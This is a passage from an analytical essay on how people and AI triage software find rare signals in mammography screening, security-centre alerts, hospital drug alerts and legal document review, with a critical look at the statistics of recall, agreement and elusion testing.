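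This history is a reason to look at which cancers the newer systems find. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8% (confidence interval −4.3% to 21.3%), which could be due to chance. This looks uncomfortably like Fenton's result, although the radiologists in PRAIM did not call back more women. MASAI provides better evidence of progress, because its radiologists found significantly more invasive cancers without a rise in false positives.

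### How overall results can improve while some cases get worse

Whether a machine helps on average depends on how often it is wrong and how people react when it is. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist working alone would rate 75% of mammograms correctly, a figure invented for illustration. Given the accuracies Dratsch and colleagues measured, she would do better with the machine as long as it was wrong less than about 8% of the time. At a 5% error rate, she would rate nearly 77% correctly, though she would still misjudge four out of five of the mammograms the machine got wrong.

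PRAIM's figures suggest that a "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful. The software also tagged images in the control group, but the radiologists there did not see the tags. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations tagged "normal". At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 among its 154,891, but it found 20. Radiologists in the AI group also spent less time on those images. However, the difference is barely statistically significant, and radiologists who switched viewers when they saw something odd could also have caused it. If the label was responsible, it led to about 16 missed cancers, while the safety net led to as many as 204 extra diagnoses in the same group.

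Lång and colleagues argue that access to the scores did not cause harmful automation bias in MASAI, because the false positive rate was unchanged. That rate can show whether radiologists followed the machine's warnings too readily, but it shows little about whether they dismissed cancers because of a low score. The interval cancers are better evidence of that, but in the total, more misses among low-scored images could be offset by fewer among high-scored ones.

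Comparing MASAI with AITIC, which used the same version of the software, gives a rough check on whether low scores made MASAI's radiologists careless. AITIC's two radiologists, who did not see the scores, found two cancers among about 10,800 ordinary mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. MASAI's single radiologists, who did see the scores, found six among 30,464. The rates are almost identical, so there is no sign of carelessness, but with only eight cancers a large difference could go unnoticed. A better test would be to run the software on the images of MASAI's control group and compare interval cancers at each score. The researchers could do this because they planned to store the trial's images for reanalysis.

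Both MASAI and PRAIM also limited the influence of the machine's output. Radiologists in MASAI read each image before seeing any marks on it, and those in PRAIM saw the safety-net alert only after giving their own verdict. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, limited that influence further by having radiologists make their final decision without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the software had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. This arrangement cannot lead anyone to abandon a correct answer, but it can add needless checks and saves no reading.

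### What an audit or intelligence office would have to match

Tumours look much the same from year to year, so software trained on old images can recognise new ones. But when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the distribution of its scores differed from that in the earlier test, and they had to reset its threshold. Fraud and espionage change far more than tumours, and an audit or intelligence office would have to recheck its system's scores and threshold every time its accounting software, suppliers or sources changed.

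Few intelligence or audit offices have anything like a cancer registry to show what reviewers missed. A false invoice may never come to light, and an analyst who dismisses a warning about an attack that is then called off will probably never learn whether the warning was genuine. Sample size is also a problem. The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up for a good chance of ruling out a 20% rise in interval cancers, at a rate of nearly two per 1,000. An office whose misses came to light a tenth as often would need about ten times as many items for the same test.

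The radiologists in MASAI were also unusually experienced. Of the 16, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years of experience could read images alone. In the comparison group, two such radiologists read every examination, a standard that hardly any security or audit team meets. Triage may therefore help an understaffed team more, but that team may also be less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

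Finally, unlike tumours, people can adapt to the software that scores them. Someone stealing from a company might split a large payment into several small ones if he learns that payments under €5,000 get low scores. In MASAI, a low score was good evidence that a woman was healthy, and the radiologists found only one cancer per 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. In audit work, once people can influence their own scores, fraud among low-scored entries can become more common without any change in the software, and an office that had stopped reading those entries would have no way to detect the increase.

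## What has been observed in security operations centres and hospitals

Field evidence from security centres and hospitals is mostly interviews, records of what people clicked, and a few studies with planted attacks. Staff and researchers often blame missed or dismissed alerts on "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least three different problems.

An analyst with 300 alerts and time to review 100 will skim or skip most of them, however attentive she is. An analyst who has learned that a rule is nearly always wrong may dismiss its alerts even when she has time to check them, which is the "cry wolf" effect. An analyst whose attention has faded after hours or months of similar work may overlook an alert even from a source she trusts. More staff would help with the lack of time but would not make analysts trust a bad rule, and a better rule would not help someone who has stopped paying attention.

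*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medical alerts, treats alert fatigue as a "unified construct" that includes both frequent dismissals and the mental shortcuts behind them. Under that definition, a high dismissal rate counts as fatigue even when clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

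*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven security centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised alerts when nothing had happened, and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools often missed real events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts seldom learn of a miss, which would explain this split.

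The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Most of the alarms it refers to were what another interviewee called *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may find outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. Other alarms came from crude rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack that uses the database command "drop table". The analysts could not switch the rule off because it also detected real attacks of that kind.

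Even better detection software cannot eliminate a harmless alert if the explanation is not in its data. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst mentioned customers whose networks go quiet on Fridays because their working week is different. A person who knows such things can tell harmless alerts from attacks when the software cannot.

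The distinction may also explain an apparent contradiction. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the earlier interview study *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Those analysts may not have counted benign triggers as false positives.

The interviews also contain evidence of learned distrust. Analysts had little respect for alerts from commercial products that gave a one-sentence description and did not disclose how they detected threats. They had more respect for alarms that combined several sources, especially under rules they had written themselves. General tiredness would not explain why analysts respected some alerts less than others. But the interviews recorded attitudes, and the study did not measure whether analysts missed more attacks when they distrusted the source.

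Employers also influence how readily analysts dismiss an alert. At centres that monitor other companies' networks, some analysts escalated almost anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Other centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

### Too many alerts to read

Some centres have more alerts than people can read. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked at large companies with fewer than 20 analysts. Even with 20 analysts on duty, each would have more than 5,000 alerts a day. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or nearly 79,000 a day. At such volumes, software has to group, rank or close most alerts, whatever the analysts' state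 of mind.

Surveys of overload are less reliable. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey by Vectra, a seller of threat-detection software, in which security staff complained that false positives caused burnout and let real threats through. Security Magazine summarises a 2022 cloud-security survey in which 79% of respondents said they had more than 500 alerts open each day, and 62% said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover.

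Vendor surveys can show that staff are unhappy, but they provide little evidence of how many attacks people miss. Someone may already have read an alert that is still open and be waiting for a reply. Respondents cannot count threats they never noticed, and a vendor has a commercial reason to ask about the shortcomings of existing tools.

### The alarm at Target

The 2013 breach at the US retailer Target is a well-known case in which people saw an alert but did not act on it, and Alahmadi and colleagues retell it in their introduction. Months before the breach, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection tool. The tool raised a high-risk alarm about malware that attackers had planted to steal customers' credit card data. Staff at Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically,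 but security staff had disabled that function.

The machine detected the signal, and so did the first people who saw it. Signals can still be lost at each handover, so end-to-end recall is the product of the recall at every stage. If the machine and two tiers of reviewers each pass on 90% of the signals they receive, only 73% get through all three.

Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but a team that was too busy or careless would have left the same record. Distrust is a better explanation for the disabled function, because Alahmadi and colleagues report that most centres avoid automatic responses for fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business.

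### How junior analysts investigate

Planting attacks lets researchers count how many analysts miss in conditions close to ordinary work. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, recruited ten tier-1 analysts, the junior staff who see alerts first, at a commercial security centre in Eindhoven. The researchers replayed recorded attacks into a copy of the centre's system and mixed the resulting alerts with others from a customer's network. Each analyst judged 80 alerts in batches of 20, each containing one attack.

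Five analysts worked as usual. The other five followed a four-stage process for gathering evidence, in which they checked whether the alert was relevant, whether other alerts were related to it, what the affected computer had been doing, and whether there was evidence that an attack had succeeded.

| | Usual method | Four-stage process |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts recognised | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
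| Harmless alerts correctly dismissed | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |

In the bell-curve model, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 for the usual method and 2.8 for the process, with the same decision threshold. If this difference is real, the process helped people recognise more signals without raising more false alarms, which most remedies for the low-prevalence effect do not do.

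The evidence for the process is thin, however. The first five recruits got it and the next five did not, so the assignment was not random. Three of the five analysts without the process accounted for 12 of their group's 15 misses, and the other two did about as well as the group that had it. A few weak recruits could therefore explain much of the difference.

The comparison group missed a third of the attack alerts. The analysts had only just joined the centre, so inexperience is a more likely cause than months of false alarms. Attacks were far more common in the study than in real work, where they were too rare for the researchers to collect. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the same analysts would probably miss a larger share of attacks in a normal week.

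Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, studied how analysts reach their decisions. Five analysts with about three months' experience thought aloud through 400 investigations. They looked at context, such as network logs, in 97% of investigations, but considered evidence about the attack or attacker in only 58%, the relevance of the rule in 53%, and related alerts in 48%. They were more thorough with alerts from planted attacks, taking a median of eight steps rather than four, but still considered related alerts in only half of those investigations.

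Some of these omissions were sensible. In 24 investigations, analysts dismissed an alert because a web server had replied "404", meaning that the requested page did not exist, so there was little point in researching the site. Relying on memory is riskier. Analysts often remarked that an alert was common, but they looked up how often it had fired only once. They may therefore spend the least time on an attacker whose activity sets off a familiar alert. In a log of response times, this would look like fading attention, although the analyst may be attentive and relying on experience.

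Analysts also find it hard to explain their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. A supervisor who later checks a closed alert may therefore have little information beyond the verdict.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

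Hospitals keep far more detailed records of how people respond to alerts than most security centres do. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the software shows a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of medication alerts, according to a 2006 review cited in Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

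Most overrides of medical alerts are appropriate. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, cite an estimate that US clinicians overrode 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014, and that 5.5 million of those overrides, just under 10%, were inappropriate. The inappropriate overrides led to about 196,600 cases of harm. A hospital cannot infer how many such mistakes its clinicians make from its override rate, because a rate of 90% may only mean that most of the warnings were useless.

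Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to try to separate possible causes of overrides. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so no cause could have lowered that rate much further. The reminders are more informative because a typical clinician accepted about a fifth of them.

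Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits per year accepted about as many as others. Ancker and colleagues concluded that complex work and uninformative alerts reduced acceptance, but workload itself did not.

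The results do not rule out a lack of time as the explanation. Visits per year partly measure whether someone works full-time, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed during each visit. The 30% drop is also roughly what would happen if clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, even if their attention and trust stayed the same. A doctor who acts on one reminder per visit accepts 50% when shown two and 33% when shown three, a relative drop of a third. Going from three to four reminders would produce a drop of a quarter.

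After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. This may be habit, but a clinician who had a good reason to override the first reminder may still have had that reason when it was repeated.

Ancker and colleagues tested for declining attention by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repeated exposure may therefore reduce responses to some alerts but not others.

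Wang and colleagues found stronger signs of habit. At a hospital campus in Singapore, they analysed 66,049 appearances of one alert that reminded doctors to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed it 91% of the time. Their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time they saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the 60th time. Senior doctors dismissed it about as quickly as junior ones.

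The researchers modelled each doctor's habit as a running score H, which starts at zero and changes after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α determines how fast the habit forms. With α = 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row bring H to 0.64. Doctors with a higher H were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients.

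However, H is a weighted record of past dismissals, so it would also predict later dismissals if a doctor had a lasting reason for them. This was likely because the alert reappeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone acted on it, and a doctor who was not responsible for the catheter might dismiss it many times. People also read familiar messages faster, so faster responses do not prove that doctors stopped thinking about the patient. A better test would be whether doctors with strong habits more often left a new patient's catheter in too long.

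The two studies' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in how clinicians responded to new reminders, but acceptance was lower among clinicians who received more repeats for the same patient. Most of the alerts in Wang's study were repeats of that kind. A security centre could therefore merge repeated alerts about one computer, as long as a later alert with new evidence still reaches someone.

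Distrust of alerts can make people feel less fatigued. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". This person would appear unaffected on a questionnaire about tiredness, although a genuine warning might be unlikely to change what they did.

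### An AI companion in a security centre

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe 14 months of fieldwork at a university's security centre. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built a "companion" based on a language model. The companion reads a ticket, searches the centre's logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report, but an analyst makes the final decision. During the last four months, experienced analysts could use it on whichever tickets they chose.

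The researchers compared 108 drafts with the reports that analysts filed. Analysts reused at least part of the text in 98 cases, often almost word for word, but they accepted the companion's verdict in only 72. The counts in the paper imply the following breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
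| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts chose a milder verdict than the companion in 34 cases and a more serious one in two. Many of the changes came from local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a type of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices.

In all seven outright conflicts, the companion classified the alert as malicious and the analyst as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear mistake by the companion, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's documentation as if it were on the computer. They considered the other six matters of judgement. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic.

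These results don't establish that the companion errs on the side of caution and misses little. If one of the 38 tickets it called benign was a real intrusion, and the analyst agreed with the draft and closed the ticket, the study would record a matching verdict and the ticket would look the same as the other 37. Comparing verdicts can reveal a missed intrusion only if either the analyst or the companion marks the ticket as suspicious.

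The analysts also read the draft before reaching their own verdicts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed far more attacks than those who judged the emails unaided. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that their analysts "were not independent evaluators for accuracy" and suggest having others redo some of the tickets. The analysts chose which tickets to give the companion, so even a perfect check of these 108 would not give the companion's miss rate for the whole queue.

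The study does contain evidence that analysts checked what they read. They hardly used the companion until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let them verify its claims quickly. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it came from, and on 12 tickets analysts filled in details that the companion's searches had failed to find. But the screenshots cover only the searches that the companion made. If it never searched the log that contains the evidence of an attack, its verdict may be wrong even when every screenshot in the draft is genuine.

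The companion may also relieve one part of alert fatigue while making another worse. Its three main users estimated that it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, though the researchers had no measured times for unaided work. One said it left more time for analysis, and near the end of the study the same analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts may catch more attacks if they spend the saved time on harder checks, but fewer if they get used to approving drafts. The amount of text they reuse doesn't show which is happening, because an analyst may copy a draft after checking it carefully or without reading it.

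### Why agreement is not recall

Companies that sell automated triage may advertise how often it agrees with human analysts. When signals are rare, even a system that detects nothing can agree with analysts 99.7% of the time.

Suppose 100,000 alerts include 100 real attacks. Analysts escalate 300 alerts, 70 of them attacks and 230 harmless. One system closes every alert. A much better one flags all 100 attacks and only 40 harmless alerts.

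| | Analysts | System that closes everything | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts flagged | 230 | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with analysts | – | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The system that closes everything differs from the analysts only on the 300 alerts they escalated. The 30 attacks that the analysts missed count in its favour because it closed those alerts too. The better system also differs from the analysts on 300 alerts. It flags the 30 attacks they missed and 40 harmless alerts they closed, and it closes the 230 harmless alerts they escalated.

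A vendor could instead report agreement only on the alerts that analysts escalated. The system that closes everything would then score zero, but the better system would score only 23%, because it rightly rejects most of the analysts' false alarms. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects agreement for chance, has a similar weakness. It is zero for the system that closes everything and only about 0.32 for the better one, because it is also calculated against the analysts' verdicts. Measuring recall requires testing the system on attacks that are known independently of those verdicts.

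## Measuring missed items in audit and document review

In US litigation and government investigations, each side must hand over the documents that the other side requests. Documents that fit the request are called *responsive*, and they are the signal in this work. Handing over too few can lead to court sanctions, so lawyers have a reason to measure recall. Some have measured it by re-reading documents that a search or a reviewer had excluded. Their tests also compare ranked lists with manual review more directly than the evidence from security centres does.

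### What lawyers believed they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals turned these into keyword searches of nearly 40,000 documents. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

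For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron used to measure recall, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents on average. The best search found 79% and the worst 3%. The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches returned, and 79% of those were relevant (the precision). When four out of five documents are useful, the search looks good regardless of what it missed. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Precision was somewhat higher for the searches that the lawyers accepted without revision (85%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

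The searches failed mainly because nobody could guess all the words people had used. According to *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), the case concerned a train that failed to stop at the end of the line. One side wrote about an "unfortunate incident", the other about an accident or a disaster, and some documents mentioned only a "problem" or a "situation".

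Even the 20% recall that Blair and Maron reported was probably too high. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to a typical request, so a random sample of the unretrieved documents would have had to be very large to estimate how many relevant ones were missed. Blair and Maron instead sampled the parts of the database where they expected to find missed documents. Their recall figures are upper estimates because they don't count missed documents elsewhere.

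### Reviewers who disagree about what counts

Blair and Maron relied on the lawyer who had made the request to judge relevance. When many people share the work, it is less clear whose judgement should count. Roitblat and colleagues used documents that Verizon had collected for a US Department of Justice investigation of its purchase of MCI. For the original review, 225 lawyers worked through 1.6 million items in about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently re-read a random sample of 5,000 documents, and two companies sorted the whole collection with their software.

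| Compared with the original review | Share of its responsive documents also flagged | Share of own flagged documents that it had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 49% | 20% |
| Team B | 54% | 18% |
| System C | 46% | 27% |
| System D | 53% | 29% |

Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. The table supports a narrower claim, that the software agreed with the original review about as well as other people did, which was poorly. The two teams also agreed with each other on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them called responsive.

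A senior Verizon lawyer, one of the three authors, then settled the 1,487 disagreements between the teams without knowing what the original reviewers had decided. If his decisions and the teams' unanimous ones are taken as correct, 955 of the 5,000 documents were responsive, and the original reviewers had flagged 216 of those, or 23%. The 225 lawyers who did the original review may have missed more than three-quarters of the responsive documents. They may also have worked from a narrower idea of what the government wanted, since they flagged 10% of the sample while the teams flagged 24% and 29%. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish missed documents from a different reading of the request.

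A single reviewer may also judge the same document differently on a second reading. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, cite a test in which an archivist judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected between 60% and 81% both times, depending on the type of record. Barnett and Godjevac, two consultants who also found low agreement among review teams, recommend statistical quality control for manual review. A recall figure therefore always depends on whose judgement counted as correct, and a ten-point difference between two methods may be smaller than the difference that would result from using another competent reviewer's judgements.

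### Ranked lists against manual review

Grossman and Cormack made the best-known case for ranked review in 2011, using results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2009, TREC's organisers wrote mock legal requests for a collection of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The University of Waterloo and the search firm H5 combined software with human reading, and read an average of only 1.9% of the collection per request. For comparison, law students or professional reviewers read unranked samples.

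| Request | Ranked: recall / precision | Manual: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% / 91% | 76% / 5% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67% / 88% | 80% / 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% / 69% | 25% / 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% / 84% | 37% / 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% / 91% | 79% / 89% |
| Average | 77% / 85% | 59% / 32% |

Ranking had much higher precision, but its advantage in recall came from only two requests, and the average difference in recall could have been due to chance. The evidence therefore supports that ranking saved nearly all the reading without lowering recall, but it doesn't establish whether ranking raised recall.

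The low base rate explains some of the poor precision of the manual reviews. If 0.3% of documents are responsive and reviewers recognise 76% of them, precision falls to 5% if they also wrongly flag about 4% of the rest. The comparison also relied on extrapolation, because the reviewers read about 7,000 documents per request rather than the whole collection.

The way TREC decided which answers were correct may also have favoured the ranked reviews. TREC first took the manual reviewers' decisions as correct. The competing groups could then appeal any decision they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer ruled on each appeal. The same lawyer had explained to the groups beforehand what counted as responsive, while the manual reviewers worked from written guidelines. The groups had a reason to find the manual reviewers' mistakes, but nobody had the same reason to find mistakes made by the groups.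 Cormack had also worked on the Waterloo entry.

Grossman and Cormack answered part of this objection by examining 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They classified the rejections themselves, judging 65% to be plain errors and only 4% to be debatable. In one plain error, which is hard to attribute to a difference of interpretation, a reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m.

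### How continuous active learning works

Sandia's alert model learned from a stock of old decisions before it ranked new alerts. In *continuous active learning*, a method that Cormack and Grossman developed, the model learns from reviewers while they work through the pile. According to Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, it needs only a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document to begin. The review then goes through a cycle:

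1. The software scores every unread document for how likely it is to be responsive.
2. It gives reviewers the highest-scoring documents.
3. The reviewers mark each one as responsive or not.
4. The software adds these decisions to its training data and scores the remaining documents again.
5. The team repeats the cycle until hardly any of the new documents are responsive, and then stops.

The review has no cut-off until the team stops, when every document the team has not reached goes into the discard pile. The method can recover from a poor start, because when a reviewer marks an email about an "unfortunate incident" as responsive, the software looks for similar wording. It will recover only if at least one such email scores high enough for somebody to read it.

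The share of responsive documents in the queue also falls during the review, from very high in the early batches to nearly zero at the end. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers will miss more of the late responsive documents, which are also the least typical. Each miss makes it look as if fewer responsive documents remain, which may persuade the team to stop. It also trains the software to treat similar documents as non-responsive. Measuring reviewers' hit rates batch by batch would show how large these effects are, but no published test of the method seems to have done this.

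### Language models as reviewers

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared a language model, Relativity's aiR for Review, with active learning on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. Robert Keeling, who led the study, summarises it in *Results Are In*, a post on the software vendor's blog. A document counted as responsive if it contained evidence that a company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing and controlled drugs. One lawyer spent about 18 hours preparing and running the language model, while 24 contract reviewers spent 1,123 hours on documents that active learning had ranked.

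An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the decisions of the language model or the contract reviewers, and marked 73 as responsive. The model had flagged 64 of these (88%) and the reviewers 47 (64%). The model's precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39% for the reviewers.

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and objected that these figures describe different tasks. The language model had the final say on its documents, while active learning only chose what the contract reviewers would read. They calculated recall for all four combinations:

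| Recall, by the expert's judgement | Machine decides | Contract reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88% | 59.5% |
| Active learning | 97% | 64% |

Active learning had thus shown reviewers about 71 of the 73 responsive documents, and reviewers had rejected 24 of them, which accounted for nearly all the misses. In the terms used for the invented pile of 100,000 items, machine recall was 0.97 and the reviewer hit rate was 0.66.

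The 97% is less impressive because active learning sent reviewers 34,409 documents, three-quarters of the collection. Only about 9% of those would have been responsive, and Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that handing them all over would be disproportionate. Their better argument is that another version of their method did about as well as the language model and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer. That version learned from the contract reviewers' decisions on only 2,000 documents, then sorted the rest by itself. However, Cormack and Grossman have an interest in their own method, and 73 responsive documents are too few to distinguish two good systems.

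The expert judgments used as the standard also changed. After the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected but the language model had flagged, this time with the model's reasons beside them, and changed ten to responsive. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that nobody tested whether the model's reasons could also lead him to reject documents he had accepted, and that no second expert judged whether the ten changes were corrections or he had merely been persuaded. Because the model had flagged all 151, every change counted in its favour, and including the ten raises its recall to 74 of 83, or 89%.

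Other recent tests have similar problems. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared the same product's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a real case. Recall is 89% in one version of the article and 83.9% in another, and both figures measure only agreement with the human reviewers. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports a vendor's test of nine models, in which the most expensive ranked second to last. With only 100 documents, one or two decisions could easily change a model's rank. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) favours models trained on a single topic and warns that the results of prompted language models depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

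### Sampling the discard pile

A team that wants to know what it missed can read a random sample of what it discarded. Lawyers call this an *elusion test*, and *elusion* is the share of the discard pile that is responsive. Multiplying elusion by the size of the pile gives an estimate of the number of missed documents. Recall can be poor even when elusion is low. In Redgrave's figures, responsive documents made up only 3% of what the contract reviewers' workflow left out, but these were 36% of all responsive documents.

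The test becomes much harder when signals are very rare. In the invented pile of 100,000 items, the machine discarded 95,000, and ten of these were signals. If the team reads 1,000 of the discards at random, each missed signal has about a 1% chance of being in the sample, so there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none.

If the pile has N items, K of which are signals, and the team samples n of them, the chance of a clean sample is roughly

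(1 − n/N)^K

To find how many missed signals a clean sample can rule out with 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for K:

K = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − n/N)

For n = 1,000 and N = 95,000, K is about 280, so a clean sample is consistent with between 0 and about 280 missed signals. The list above the cut-off held 90 signals, so machine recall could be between 24% and 100%.

To rule out ten or more missed signals, the team would need to read a sample of about 24,600 items, nearly five times as many as it originally read, and find no signals. In this example it would probably find some, because ten signals were missed and the sample would contain two or three of them on average. If the team found a few, it could at least estimate the total.

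These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every signal in the sample. At a hit rate of 0.70, the required sample rises to about 35,100. The low-prevalence effect could push the hit rate lower still.

Reviewers' false positives have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate of missed signals. If they wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten apparent misses. Scaling that up to the whole pile of 95,000 gives an estimate of 950 missed signals when there are only ten. The team therefore has to investigate every apparent miss before scaling up the count.

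Comparing several machines does not replace a random sample. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers screened scientific papers in four ways, using people and language models. All four methods rejected the same 209 records. A later run with another model kept 13 of these, and two of the 13 deserved a full reading. Nobody retrieved the other 196, so the number of relevant papers among them is unknown.

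### Misses outside the discard pile

The elusion test also does not count signals that a reviewer saw and rejected. In the invented example, reviewers recognised 76.5 signals, dismissed 13.5 and never saw ten. If the elusion sample contained no signals, the team would estimate a recall of 100%, although its true end-to-end recall was 76.5%.

This happened in the Redgrave study. A sample of the documents that active learning had discarded contained nothing responsive, so the tool reported 100% recall, while the expert's sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example of the remedy, in which the team draws separate samples from three groups:

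| | Marked responsive | Marked not responsive | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Using an elusion test alone would mean treating all 250,000 marked documents as correct and counting only the 80,000 that nobody had read as missed, for a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

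The gap can be almost as large in practice. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of estimate in an Irish lawsuit. In five of its results quoted by ACEDS, the elusion test gave recalls of 94%, 91%, 89%, 67% and 40%, while the fuller samples gave 65%, 55%, 69%, 42% and 24%. In two US cases, one over insulin prices and one over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, judges rejected proposals to rely on an elusion test alone and required samples from all three groups.

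The ACEDS article's arithmetic is correct, though its writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests. The fuller method counts every disagreement between the original reviewer and the checker as someone's error, which is a weakness because Roitblat's results suggest that even careful people will disagree a good deal. The checkers should not know which group a document came from, since they may look less closely at one that somebody has already rejected.

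### Looking just below the cut-off

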